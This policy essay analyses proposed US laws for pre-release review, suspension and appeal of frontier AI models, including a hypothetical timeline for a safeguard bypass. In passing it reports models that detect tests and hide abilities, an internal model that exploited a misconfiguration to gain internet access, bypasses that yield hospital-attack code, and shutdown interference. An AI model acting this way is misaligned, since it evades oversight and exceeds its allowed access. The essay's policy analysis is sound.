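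A drug trial can measure how often a pill causes liver damage because the pill stays the same and patients, unlike people who want to misuse an AI model, do not look for ways to make the product fail. If testers try *n* independent attacks on a model, each with probability *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. So after 10,000 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be 0.03%. If users made a million similar attempts, up to about 300 might succeed.

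Even that calculation is optimistic, because real attackers will not choose their methods from the testers' list. Once one attacker finds a bypass, thousands of others can copy it. Anthropic says government testers thought highly of Fable 5's original safeguards, but Amazon's researchers got around them.

Some models also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to test them reliably before release. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or follow rules it would otherwise break.

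Tests are much better at finding danger than at showing that a model is safe. If a model gives a novice a working plan for a biological weapon, the reviewer does not need a statistical argument to hold it back. A model that passes should receive a certificate stating only what the reviewers tested, how hard they tried and when. Calling the model safe would claim more than the reviewers know, and might encourage customers to take fewer precautions.

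### The standard for refusal

MeriTalk reports that under Gottheimer's bill, release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. This would give the agency broad freedom to respond to new dangers, but developers also need to know in advance what would lead to a refusal.

Under the FRONTIER Act's general standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA makes a similar comparison for many devices, but it works less well for a general-purpose model with millions of users. Suppose a model brings $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. But if another month's work on its safeguards would halve the risk, the delay would cost about $1.7 billion in lost benefits and save $5 billion in expected losses, so the developer should wait.

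The reviewer should therefore ask whether a reasonable delay or restriction would reduce the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks. This question is also easier to answer, because the reviewer doesn't have to estimate the total value of a model with so many uses.

AI models will still develop new abilities that the written standard does not cover. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a standing procedure for the same problem in aircraft. When the existing rules are inadequate for a novel or unusual design feature, the agency writes special conditions that must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The agency publishes these conditions, usually after asking for comments, and the manufacturer must meet them in addition to the other rules that apply.

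The ordinary rules did not properly address the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, so the FAA issued special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and another forced a plane to land in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 by then. The FAA grounded the American planes and let them fly again about three months later with a redesigned battery system. The special conditions had given Boeing a way to get a new technology approved, but they could not make up for gaps in what both the company and the agency knew.

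Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested aviation as a model for AI. Special conditions could work well for a new feature such as an agent that runs for weeks without supervision. The reviewer could require a reliable way to stop the agent and limits on which computers it can access, and publish these conditions for other developers. De Novo classification does something similar for medical devices. But the FAA can require *equivalent* safety only because it has detailed ordinary rules to compare with, so AI regulators would have to write a basic standard first.

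### Who may block a model, and who may appeal

Anthropic's draft has the strictest limits on officials. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Other agencies could not suspend the model, according to Baker Botts.

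Under this arrangement, Commerce could not have shut down Anthropic's models in June with a letter, so Anthropic clearly benefits. A judge is still a good protection against political misuse, whoever suggests one, although Lorica argues that AI companies should not write their own rules. A government that wanted to punish a company would have to show evidence of a specific danger to someone it could not easily fire. The main disadvantage is delay, which Congress could reduce by letting a judge issue a temporary order within hours on preliminary evidence.

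This would also help with free speech. People use models to write political speeches and discuss religion, so requiring a licence to release one can look like requiring a licence to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case applied the same requirements to source code. Courts have not settled how far these requirements apply to AI models, but a cautious legislature would include them. It should also allow refusals only for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and forbid reviewers from considering a model's political opinions.

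People other than developers also have an interest in the decision. A hospital that loses access to a model, or a security researcher who thinks a dangerous one has passed review, may have evidence that neither the developer nor the government wants to discuss. These outside parties probably should not all be able to delay a release by suing. A simple compromise would let them submit evidence and require the reviewer to answer serious points in its published decision.

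### Changes after release and use before it

Gottheimer's bill requires another NSA review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act only requires the developer to publish a new report before or at the time of the change. It defines substantial modification partly by how the developer offers the model, so publishing the model's weights or letting customers retrain it could count. This is sensible because both can make a model more dangerous without improving its abilities.

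Developers change their models too often to wait 30 days each time. They could agree on a change control plan with the reviewer in advance, as medical device makers do. A change that only strengthens safeguards should go ahead immediately. Otherwise customers would have to keep using the version with weaker safeguards while the reviewer examined the change.

Reviews at release also miss a model's earlier use inside the company, which may spend months using it to write code or train its successor. In September 2026, according to Lorica, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. A review that began shortly before public release would have come too late.

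Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifiers must examine the risks of internal use, and large developers must send Commerce a summary of those risks, normally every three months. The Future of Life Institute would require tests before a company uses a system at all. This could be hard to apply, because researchers have to run a model to find out what it can do. A company could instead run a containment test before giving a model access to the internet or to the systems that train new models.

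Lorica also mentions proposals to keep a model out of internal research until the public has used it for three to nine months. He is sceptical because ordinary customers' use cannot show what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools. Outside evaluators working within the company are more likely to find out. According to New Jersey 101.5, Amodei has promised to give them "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman quickly made a similar commitment. These promises are voluntary, but a law could make them permanent.

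### An emergency clause with an end date

Reviewers will miss some dangers, so even a good route needs an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act has the most careful version. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with nearly the same damage and casualty thresholds as Anthropic's draft. Before acting, the secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for this, the secretary would have to explain why in writing.

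The first order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the department must share the information it relied on and prove its case. It can then issue a final order for 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state what would end it. The June order against Anthropic did poorly on most of these points.

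Some weaknesses remain. Courts can hear only constitutional claims against the first order until a final one replaces it, so the June restrictions would probably still have ended before a judge ruled. The commerce secretary also either decides the hearing on the secretary's own order or chooses the person who conducts it. An independent hearing officer would improve this at little cost.

The bill also bars every other part of the government, including the president, from restricting a model for the same reason. An official could still give another reason, such as the risk that a foreign army will use the model. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring the same hearing and time limits whenever export controls make a developer withdraw a model that it offers to the public.

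The AI Kill Switch Act gives the developer less protection. The developer has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal, so the secretary can reject the request without giving a reason. The developer can also go directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for orders, but it does require the secretary to make the response proportionate to the incident. The secretary could suspend one dangerous user and leave the model available to everyone else.

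### One bypass under two bills

Suppose both bills are in force and a large developer releases a model called Osprey. The developer has enough revenue, spending and computing power to fall under both bills. On day 3, a researcher reports a bypass that makes Osprey write code for attacking hospital computers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has already published its safety report. It does not have to report the bypass as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been harmed, the weights have not been stolen and the model is still under control. But if its verifier decides that Osprey now poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary notifies the developer on day 4. If the developer installs a better safeguard the next day, the secretary may not need to do anything more.

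Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary probably has to wait for a "covered incident" before ordering a shutdown. Examples include a model interfering with its own shutdown or causing at least $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. A bypass that nobody has used to cause harm does not clearly qualify. The definition also covers a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. An official might argue that a bypassed model does this, but that reading would make almost every successful bypass grounds for a shutdown.

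The table assumes that the developer does not fix the problem and that a criminal uses the bypass on day 10 to cause $150 million of damage. An order under the first bill might have prevented that attack.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Researcher reports the bypass | The same, but probably no power to act |
| 4 | Commerce notifies the developer | No order |
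| 6 | Commerce suspends Osprey's coding functions | No order |
| 7 | Developer requests a hearing | No order |
| 11 | Suspension continues | Homeland Security orders a shutdown |
| 13 | Suspension continues | Last day to request reconsideration |
| 18 | Suspension continues | Silence counts as a refusal |
| 37 | Last day for the hearing decision | Shutdown continues |
| 44 | Suspension ends unless Commerce has issued a final order | Shutdown continues |
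| 71 | Any final order is open to court review | Last day to go to the appeals court |

The FRONTIER Act is better suited to this case because it lets officials act before anyone is hurt. But Osprey's developer could argue, as Anthropic did, that rival models can write the same code, and the bill is unclear about whether that matters. One part of its definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". Another part excludes publicly accessible information, but only if it has a source other than a foundation model. A court might therefore disagree with the developer that help from a competitor's chatbot counts as publicly available. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text, because the answer could determine whether an order is lawful.

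If the bypass revealed only minor, well-known flaws, the commerce secretary could not use the emergency power. The developer could repair the safeguard while customers kept using Osprey.

### Foreign and openly released models

The same bypass would be much harder to deal with if the developer had published Osprey's weights, because an order could not control copies that people already had, and those people could remove any safeguards. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses this by expressly covering open-source release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a covered model without taking part in the testing programme.

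Open models also let universities and small companies study AI without depending on a large developer, so a review should not become a general obstacle to publishing them. If testers found no dangerous ability even after removing the safeguards and retraining the model, they should let the developer publish it.

American law can do little to stop a foreign developer from posting model weights on a foreign website. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. A criminal could still download one. Critics can therefore reasonably object that strict American reviews may delay domestic companies while equally capable foreign models remain available.

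The objection is strongest when a comparable model is already public, and weaker when an American company is about to release a model that nobody else can match, because defenders then gain from a head start. Before extending a delay, the reviewer should check what attackers can already obtain, and it should allow the American model's release once the delay no longer protects anyone.
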